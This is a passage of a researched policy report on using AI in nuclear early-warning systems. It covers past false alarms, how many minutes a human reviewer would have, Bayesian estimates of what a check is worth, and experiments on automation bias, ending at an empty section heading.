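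The radar had detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, which also turned out to be an object falling from orbit.

The confidence rating had previously seemed a good guide. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed his confidence as "no" in every case. This rating may not be equivalent to the one Odom describes, which seems to be the radar's report rather than a formal judgement by the commander. But anyone who had learned from those seven cases to trust a high rating would have been misled by the next two.

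### What Petrov decided

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre outside Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

Petrov had little to compare the warning with. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and as an engineer he knew the system was new and had faults. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, add that ground radars had not detected any missiles. That was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first few minutes, because missiles launched from the American interior would still have been below the radars' horizon.

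Petrov later said that he decided after about five minutes and thought the odds that the alarm was real were roughly even. No public document establishes how long he was allowed, though popular versions sometimes give him the missiles' whole flight time, about half an hour, or describe five minutes as a fixed deadline. He became certain that the alarm was false only later, when no missiles appeared on radar or landed.

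Petrov could assess the warning and report his assessment, but he did not decide whether to launch Soviet missiles. His superiors would have passed a warning to the General Staff, which would have advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Nazir and Imtiaz write that Petrov "did not report", but they also say he called army headquarters to report a malfunction, so he did report his judgement that the system was wrong. Their claim that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" in the political climate of 1983 is too strong, because several people above him could still have rejected the warning.

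The climate was still dangerous, so it mattered what the duty officer told Soviet leaders. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, made it the service's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

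Petrov's judgement was correct, but turning his reasoning into a rule would be risky because a country might begin an attack with only a few missiles aimed at leaders or command centres. He also knew the warning system's faults unusually well. Another officer with the same authority but less of that knowledge might have passed the warning on.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from northern Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile fired from a submarine. Launching a single missile would have made some military sense, because a high-altitude nuclear explosion might disable Russian radars before a larger attack.

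Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

Some analysts describe the incident as one of the closest approaches to nuclear war, while others think that Russia's system handled an unusual track much as intended and that Yeltsin exaggerated his part. In either case, his subordinates did not resolve the warning before it reached him. The most useful evidence for resolving it was a letter that Russia already had. As with the Soviet training launches of March 1980, a second type of sensor could not have settled the question.

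### Operators who fired

In non-nuclear air defence, the check has sometimes failed. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

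The Navy's investigation found that Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, though popular accounts often blame Aegis for the mistake. Crew members had reported a descent and a military code. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. Before firing, the captain told his superior at another headquarters that he intended to shoot down an F-14 if it kept approaching. The superior agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he was relying on the captain's mistaken description.

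The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq better illustrate the problem of trusting a machine. On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile-defence battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the battery lacked communications that could have given it a wider picture of nearby aircraft. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile.

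Depp and Scharre point out that humans were in the loop in both Patriot cases but did not fully understand the system and were not effectively in control. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software. Laboratory research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for other evidence, may help explain such failures.

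These cases are an imperfect guide to nuclear warning. The crews believed they were about to be hit, had authority to fire in self-defence and could have died by waiting if the attack had been real. An officer in a nuclear warning centre cannot launch a missile, but could misclassify a threat in the same way and pass the error to someone who can, as the Vincennes captain did when he described an airliner as a fighter.

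### Which safeguards would survive AI?

Officers caught the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 mainly by comparing NORAD's processed picture with separate data from satellites and coastal radars. They could see at once that the two disagreed. An AI system that merged those data before anyone saw them would prevent this comparison, unless the command posts kept the direct feeds. In June, it also helped that several centres saw different versions of the data. If all of them had received the same wrong picture, two of Hart and Goldwater's three reasons for doubt would still have applied, but nobody could have noticed conflicting numbers.

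Even with direct feeds, some AI errors would be harder to catch. The 1980 chip altered the numbers downstream of the sensors, so the sensor screens were empty. A machine-learning classifier might instead mislabel a real patch of heat as a missile, and an officer who checked the satellite data would find the heat there. This is closer to Petrov's problem than to SAC's. Petrov had to rely on a suspicion about the attack pattern and his knowledge of the equipment.

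Implausible patterns helped officers recognize the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, but the simulated attack of November 1979 looked realistic by design. Machine-learning systems trained on simulated attacks could produce similarly convincing errors. A language model can also turn a mistaken assumption into a coherent account of an adversary's plan, without the odd numbers that made officers suspicious in June 1980.

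Those officers also had frequent practice with misleading warnings. NORAD representatives told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults might send false information two or three times a year. Brown wrote that there were also 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed. A more accurate system would give its operators less practice at rejecting warnings. They would also have more reason to believe each new warning, and would usually be right to believe it. The danger is that, after years of good performance, they would also believe a rare false warning, particularly if nobody could inspect the system's reasoning to see why that case was different.

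Repeated false alarms can also make people distrust and ignore a real one, which Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who handled the June errors so well could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. A good check must still let people accept a true warning, and none of these false alarms tested whether they could.

Political tension varied more between these false alarms than accounts of lucky escapes suggest. The 1995 rocket launch came when relations between Russia and the West were fairly good. The June 1980 alarms followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though the superpowers were not in a direct military confrontation. Petrov's alarm came at one of the tensest points of the Cold War. AI could make a tense period more dangerous if a predictive system had already warned that an attack was likely and officers treated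 that prediction as evidence that a false launch warning was real.

### The alarms that ended well

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, but that cannot establish that the checks were reliable. If one had, there might be few people left to study these incidents, so those who study them would be survivors whether the checks worked well or people were merely lucky.

Counting every alarm in a period, instead of only the famous ones, reduces this problem. None of the 147 conferences on possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted reached the president. If the cases were independent and equally difficult, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% per case. But many were probably easy to dismiss. Even if each of the four threat assessment conferences had had a 50% chance of going further, all four would have stopped there about one time in 16. The record is good,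 but it includes too few difficult cases to show that the check was reliable.

The documents also show failures short of war, even though every alarm ended safely. SAC started its bombers' engines twice in four days because of the same fault. Before November 1979, NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing but had been refused the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. According to a GAO summary, the auditors testified in 1985 that false events had continued.

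Brown assured Carter in June 1980 that human safeguards would catch all false alerts. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, disputes that kind of confidence. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also thinks that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the design of the system was at fault. Sagan's argument is persuasive because the checks have never been tested against the combination he describes: a false warning that looks realistic, agrees with other evidence and arrives when leaders expect an attack.

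Secrecy leaves further gaps in the record. The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. The public history of Soviet and Russian alarms depends heavily on Petrov's recollections and Yeltsin's remarks, and China has published no comparable record. Officers may have dismissed many undisclosed alarms in seconds, which would make the checks look better, or some alarms may have gone further than any described here.

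## How many minutes would a reviewer have, and how much would a check be worth?

American officers took nearly six minutes to reject the false attack of November 1979, and Petrov decided after about five. A reviewer checking an AI-generated warning before the president saw nuclear options would have about as long, but existing steps already fill that time.

### Thirty minutes of flight, or fifteen

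Blair gives a time for each step after Russia launches an ICBM. The table below subtracts those times from a 30-minute ICBM flight and from a 15-minute flight by a missile fired from a submarine close to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the 15-minute figure. The submarine column is only a rough guide because it assumes that every step would take as long as it does for an ICBM.

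| Step | Land-based missile (minutes) | Nearby submarine (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Satellites detect the launch | −1 | −1 |
| Warning crews report their confidence | −3 | −3 |
| Staff notify the president and assemble advisers | −5 | −5 |
| STRATCOM briefs the president | −1 | −1 |
| President decides | −7 | −7 |
| Pentagon confirms the president's identity and sends the order | −3 | −3 |
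| Crews authenticate the order and launch the ICBMs | −7 | −7 |
| Left over | 3 | −12 |

The three minutes left over in the land-based case may not exist, because Blair expects the first warheads to land 27 to 30 minutes after launch. Even if they do, the spare minutes would come too late to help a reviewer, who has to finish before the briefing begins at nine minutes.

That leaves the eight minutes between detection and briefing. The warning crews use the first three to reach their confidence rating. During the other five, staff contact the president and dial in advisers, and a reviewer with no part in those calls could work without delaying anyone. So a check that starts when the crews report would have about five minutes.

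The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) gives a tighter estimate for the crews. Satellites would detect a missile within three minutes of launch, and the crews would then have at most three or four minutes to decide whether the warning was genuine and pass it on. In two past false alarms, crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data. Both crews were relieved of duty, which gives officers who know about it a strong reason to be quick. If those eight minutes began at detection, the crews finished just as Blair's briefing would have started.

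A reviewer who waited for radar would need longer. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch. If the briefing waited for radar detection, the president would have one to six minutes to decide instead of seven.

Estimates of how much time the president would have vary widely. Blair said roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and between 30 seconds and 12 minutes in a talk summarised in the Abolition Forum's *Risks Arising from Peacetime Nuclear Operations*. The Union of Concerned Scientists also gives 12 minutes as the maximum but thinks the real figure is probably much lower. Lewis's interactive timeline, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) puts the time at potentially less than 20 minutes, apparently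 counting from detection.

Part of the disagreement is about how long a launch takes. Lewis has written elsewhere that the launch process for ICBMs takes two minutes. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair allows ten minutes between the decision and the last missile leaving its silo. These estimates are outside or old, so a time budget based on them could be wrong by several minutes, about as long as the review itself.

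Whichever estimate is right, a review that ran past the start of the briefing would leave the president less time to decide. If the president had seven minutes, as Blair estimates, five extra minutes of checking would leave two.

If AI sped up the crews' three-minute assessment, as its supporters hope, a reviewer could have most of those three minutes. Higgins wants leaders to use AI in this way and warns against using it to rush decisions. But a faster classifier wouldn't guarantee that the minutes saved go to checking its output. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, and noted that leaders could gain time in other ways, perhaps with less risk.

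### A submarine close to the coast

For a submarine-launched missile, the table shows a shortfall of 12 minutes. Even a president who decided instantly would be five minutes too late to launch the whole ICBM force. With RAND's figure of seven minutes for launching, an instant decision would still come two minutes too late. With Lewis's figure of two minutes, the president would have three minutes to decide. Radars near the coast might confirm such a launch sooner than the northern radars could confirm an ICBM, but the missile would arrive just as soon.

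Some submarine missiles could arrive even faster by flying on a depressed trajectory, a lower, flatter path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres. The flight would take about as long as bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. The CIA (1982) had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing such missiles, and believed that doing so would require extensive changes to existing missiles or a new design. The studies disagree about what existing missiles could do, and neither establishes that any country has prepared to attack this way.

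Gronlund and Wright add that hitting hardened targets on a depressed trajectory would require a warhead that can manoeuvre. The fastest attacks would therefore threaten bombers and leaders more than ICBM silos. Bombers can take off without anyone considering nuclear use, but leaders who expect to die within minutes may feel they have to decide at once. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) call an attack on national leaders the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time.

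Blair's timeline also includes stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast. These would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning to review.

### When a check can take longer

All these deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch the ICBMs before an attack destroys them. Chambers and colleagues argue that the pressure to do so would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy the ICBMs, a scenario they consider extremely unlikely. If a few missiles were heading for a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of ICBMs, as well as its submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that even during the Cold War, a president might have had more time to assess a limited attack or a nuclear war that grew out of fighting in Europe.

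The time for review depends on what the warning shows. If it shows five missiles, as Petrov's did, leaders can wait for radar or even for signs of an explosion. If it shows hundreds, as in November 1979, the president can't wait that long and still keep the option of launching before they land. A false report of a massive raid would be an AI system's most dangerous error, and people would have the least time to catch it.

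The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that just having the option to launch on warning puts pressure on officers and leaders to act quickly, even if they decide to wait. Abandoning the option would ease that pressure, though its defenders think this would weaken deterrence.

Strategic warning usually allows more time. Chambers and colleagues distinguish windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or a few days. Over several hours, a reviewer could go back to the original intelligence reports, look for an innocent explanation and ask for new satellite images. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about those meant to support a rapid decision.

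Having hours to review an assessment helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that watch teams across the US government had followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War, which gave them a sense of what was normal, but that this vigilance had since atrophied.

A strategic assessment can also create a deadline. If an AI system predicted that an adversary would fire within the hour, officials might consider striking the adversary's missiles first. They would then have less than an hour to check the prediction, and that limit would come only from the prediction itself. If the predicted time were wrong, or the system had given none, they might actually have days.

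### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a reviewer with enough time may add very little. The value of a check depends on how rare attacks are and which mistakes the reviewer would catch.

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a system that flags suspicious events as attacks, it is:

P(attack, given a flag) = P(flag, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(flag)

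P(flag) covers every flag, whether the event was an attack or harmless.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 suspicious events is an attack, and that an AI system flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. Out of a million events, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags would be real, so a flagged event has about a 1% chance of being an attack.

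This system has a 99% chance of flagging an attack if there is one. A leader needs to know the chance that there is an attack if the system raises a flag, which is much lower because there are so many more harmless events that the system could mistake for attacks.

The flag is still informative because it raises the estimated probability of an attack about 100-fold, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

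Real attacks are much rarer than in this example. The Space Force counts about 6,500 potential missile events each month. If 1 in 10,000 of them were a nuclear attack, an attack would occur about every six or seven weeks. A real warning system would also have to raise far fewer false alarms, since a 1% rate would produce about 65 a month. The true probabilities are unknown, but a lower probability of attack makes it even more likely that any given alarm is false.

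### What a second channel adds

A second channel, such as a radar, might also flag 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. If its errors are independent of the AI's, the radar is no more likely to flag a harmless event that the AI flagged than any other harmless event. It would then flag about 98 of the 99 attacks that the AI flagged and about 100 of the AI's 9,999 false alarms. When both channels flag an event, the chance of attack rises from about 1% to about 50%.

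Suppose instead that the second channel repeats half of the AI's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty satellite data. About 5,000 false alarms would then get through along with the 98 real attacks, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would be only about 1.9%. Even a small overlap makes confirmation much less reliable. If the second channel repeated just 5% of the AI's false alarms, the chance would be about 16%.

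Testing the channels separately might not reveal this problem. A channel could flag only 1% of harmless events and still repeat half of the AI's false alarms, as long as it made few mistakes elsewhere. It would look as accurate as the independent radar. To find the overlap, testers would have to give both channels the same difficult events and count how often they failed together.

The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the same danger in warning systems generally, where several signs of attack can look independent but have a common cause. Chambers and colleagues have more confidence in existing safeguards, citing dual phenomenology and the conferences, which bring in multiple independent sources of information. But they concede that varied sources are harder to include when time is shorter. Time pressure can therefore make a check worse as well as shorter, because the evidence that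 arrives first may come from the system under review.

Higgins recommends that leaders always be able to compare AI conclusions with independent sources, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Different training data would help if one dataset contained errors that the others did not, but much less if all the algorithms received the same corrupted sensor feed or if every dataset relied on similar simulations of a nuclear attack.

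### Treating the reviewer as a channel

The same calculation applies to a person. Suppose a reviewer in the invented example sees every event the AI flags and approves 99% of the real attacks and 90% of the false alarms. The reviewer would approve about 98 real attacks and 8,999 false alarms, so an approved warning would have about a 1.1% chance of being real, barely higher than before the review.

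A reviewer who approves the same share of real attacks but only 10% of false alarms lets through about 1,000 false alarms, so a warning this reviewer approves has about a 9% chance of being real. Both reviewers would satisfy a rule that a human must approve the assessment, but a warning approved by this one is about eight times as likely to be real as a warning approved by the other.

The difference depends on the ratio between each reviewer's two approval rates. The first reviewer's approval multiplies the odds of attack by only 1.1 (99% divided by 90%), while the other's multiplies them by 9.9. A reviewer who approves everything has a multiplier of exactly one and adds no information. The same is true of one who approves half of the warnings by tossing a coin, because refusals help only if the reviewer refuses false alarms more often than real attacks.

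A weak review can be worse than none if leaders overestimate it. The phrase "verified by a human" doesn't distinguish between the two reviewers, so a president could mistake the first for the second and believe that the chance of attack was 9% when it was really 1.1%.

To know how much an approval is worth, planners would need to measure how often reviewers approve false alarms. Experiments on people working with automated systems offer some evidence of how often this happens. Confidence that isn't based on measurement can be badly misplaced. The Union of Concerned Scientists recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000 flights. Engineers had estimated about 1 in 100, and the shuttle program had two fatal accidents in 135 flights.

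### Rejecting a real attack

A check that stops more false alarms will usually stop some true ones too. In the invented example, the AI misses one attack in 100. If officials required an independent second channel to agree, they would miss about two in 100. If they responded when either channel flagged an event, they would catch 99.99% of attacks. But harmless events would then trigger about 19,900 alarms, and only 0.5% of all alarms would be real.

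Reviewers face the same trade-off. A very sceptical reviewer who approved 1% of false alarms and 70% of real attacks would raise the chance that an approved warning was real to about 41%. But that reviewer would also reject about 30 of the 99 attacks the AI had correctly flagged.

Chambers and colleagues note that leaders might order nuclear strikes because of a false warning, or that the system might not give a president the chance to act in time when acting would have helped. They think leaders are extremely unlikely to launch a massive ICBM strike in response to no threat at all, partly because staff caught the past false alarms. They worry more that leaders in the middle of a war will misread a real event, such as a limited nuclear strike, and respond in a way that makes the war worse. Human verification would also have to cover misreadings of real events.

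How certain a president should be of an attack before launching depends on how bad each error would be. If launching on a false alarm were nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, launching would make sense only if the chance of attack were above 90%. Every peacetime combination in this example gives a chance well below that.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for acting on a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that nobody can recall a missile or destroy it in flight after launch. A president who wrongly rejects a warning could still respond with submarines, but the country might lose its ICBMs and, if the attack killed its leaders or cut their communications, perhaps its ability to respond in an organised way. Those who fear that outcome most will accept a lower threshold.

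### In a crisis

A real attack is more likely during a crisis, so the same flag is more likely to be correct. The next table shows the invented example with a starting probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 and everything else unchanged.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in quiet times (1 in 10,000) | Chance of attack in a crisis (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag alone | 1% | 50% |
| AI flag and an independent channel | 50% | 99% |
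| AI flag and a channel that repeats half its false alarms | 1.9% | 66% |
| AI flag and a reviewer who approves 90% of false alarms | 1.1% | 52% |
| AI flag and a reviewer who approves 10% of false alarms | 9% | 91% |

Analysts disagree about whether it is safer to use this political context when judging a warning. Chambers and colleagues count it as a safeguard, because assessors can use the international situation to judge how likely a warning is to be false. The Union of Concerned Scientists treats it as a hazard, because a crisis may make assessors more likely to believe a warning. The calculation supports using context, provided that the starting probability is roughly right. If officials believe that probability is 1 in 100 when it is still 1 in 10,000, they will think a flag means a 50% chance of attack when the true chance is 1%.

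The error rates may also change in a crisis. Both sides may move forces, hold exercises and jam sensors, which gives a classifier more unusual but harmless events to misread. If the AI flagged 10% of harmless events instead of 1%, the chance that a flag meant a real attack would fall from 50% to about 9%. A reviewer who approved 10% of false alarms in quiet times might also approve far more when expecting a war.

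Rejecting a flag is also harder to justify in a crisis. In quiet times, if the more careful reviewer in the table rejects a flag, the chance of attack falls to about 1 in 9,000. In a crisis, the chance after the same reviewer rejects a flag is still about 1 in 90, slightly higher than after an unchecked flag in quiet times.

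## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes under time pressure?

The value of a human review depends largely on how many of the machine's false alarms the reviewer approves. In the psychology studies below, people accepted wrong advice from machines between about 8% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on who they were, what they saw first and how often the machine was wrong.

### Errors of omission and commission

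Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a warning crew might overlook a real missile because software had discarded its track. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as a crew would if it confirmed a false launch because software had flagged it.

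Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the fullest account of their method. Eighty students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who had not reacted by then missed the event.

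Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, and students who had the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students without one. For another six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed 65% of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

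The students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Students who had the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Average performance, which would favour adopting the aid, matters less in nuclear warning because one false alarm that persuades a president could outweigh years of slightly better routine work.

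The students responded correctly to about 94% of the events where the aid was right, and followed it on 65% of those where it was wrong. If a reviewer approved true and false warnings at those respective rates, each approval would multiply the odds of an attack by only roughly 1.4.

Professional pilots also trusted a false alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

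Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked the radar data may therefore be mistaken. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

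### A second person, a reminder and a lesson

Missile-warning crews work in teams, so it matters whether a second person helps. Skitka's next experiment used the same simulator with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

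The crews also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

Neither the second person nor the reminder made a significant difference to either kind of error. Crews who had to check followed 55% of wrong instructions, compared with 64% for crews who could check but didn't have to, a difference that could be due to chance. The lesson about the two kinds of error did help, though crews who received it still followed 43%. Nothing reduced errors of omission, which averaged 31% across all the crews. That may be because, when the machine gives no instruction, people have nothing to check and no reason to look at a particular moment.

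The experiment had only eight crews for each combination of crew size, training and reminder, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The second student was also busy and looking at the same screen as the first. The officers who rejected NORAD's false display in November 1979 were at other command posts and had separate data. Skitka's result is a reason to doubt that a second signature would improve a review, but it is little evidence of how a second person with different evidence would affect it.

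### Rare errors are harder to catch

People also miss targets more often when those targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses were hasty button presses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that in an easier search, volunteers who could correct their answers missed few rare targets. Wolfe's group later used harder pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. The radiologists missed 12% in a set of mammograms where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening.

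Much of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. People who almost never find a target become quicker to answer "nothing there", so they miss more real targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

In nuclear warning, the mistake a reviewer is likely to make depends on what they are checking. If the software is nearly always right when it identifies a track as a missile, a reviewer who has agreed with it a thousand times will tend to agree even when it is wrong. A reviewer judging whether the country is under nuclear attack might instead reject a real warning, because every such warning so far has been false and the reviewer is used to rejecting them.

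A more accurate AI system would send reviewers fewer false warnings, but they would be less likely to catch each one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

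In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested AI advice on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds, depending on the round, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

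Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

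These figures measure how often people changed their answers, including from wrong to right. Many participants also had good reason to take advice. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart is not showing bias by deferring to an adviser described as extensively tested.

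Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured automation bias directly in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases and the comparison group in 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

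Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes AI, may explain the gap, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also scored higher than the public during practice (77% compared with 52%) and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The adjustment should account for some of these differences but probably not all.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, as it would be in most real settings, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A cadet who relied on it would have followed more wrong advice from the "tested" adviser. A false assurance that an AI warning system had passed its tests could mislead officers in the same way.

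The next table puts the results for wrong machine advice side by side.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | Students with the aid | 65% |
| Skitka, second experiment | Crews told they could check | 64% |
| Skitka, second experiment | Crews told they must check | 55% |
| Skitka, second experiment | Crews taught about the two errors | 43% |
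| Kahn and colleagues | Young adults who had attended university | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | 8% |

The experiments differ too much to show that people have become far better at resisting wrong advice from machines since the 1990s. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and changing it meant admitting a mistake, whereas Skitka's students saw the aid's instruction first. The AI in the aircraft test was also wrong about half the time, while the students' aid was wrong on about one event in eight. A nuclear reviewer would be in a position closer to the students', because the machine would usually be right and the reviewer would see its conclusion before forming their own.

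### Experience

Nuclear warning officers would be experts, and their expertise might offer some protection against a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the supposed AI was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Experience helped considerably, but wrong advice still misled experts on images they would normally read well.

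The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experienced too. They had presumably learned from years of flying that engine-fire alerts are usually right. Experience helps a reviewer catch a machine's mistakes only if it includes seeing the machine fail. Petrov had that kind of experience with the Soviet satellite system and knew its faults.

### Rejecting correct advice

People can also dismiss a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes incident as an example. In their account, the ship's computer correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification. In nuclear warning, the equivalent would be dismissing a correct warning of an attack.

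In the aircraft test, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. They conclude that whatever made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

That 44% is probably too high. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and counts 516 of them for the cadets. But the 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine of those, or about 524, came with AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include almost every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate could be much lower, and the trials would need to be recounted to check the claim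 that rejecting good advice is the more common error.

Kahn and colleagues note that participants who kept their own answers might simply have been confident in what they had seen, so keeping one's own answer does not always mean distrusting the machine.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

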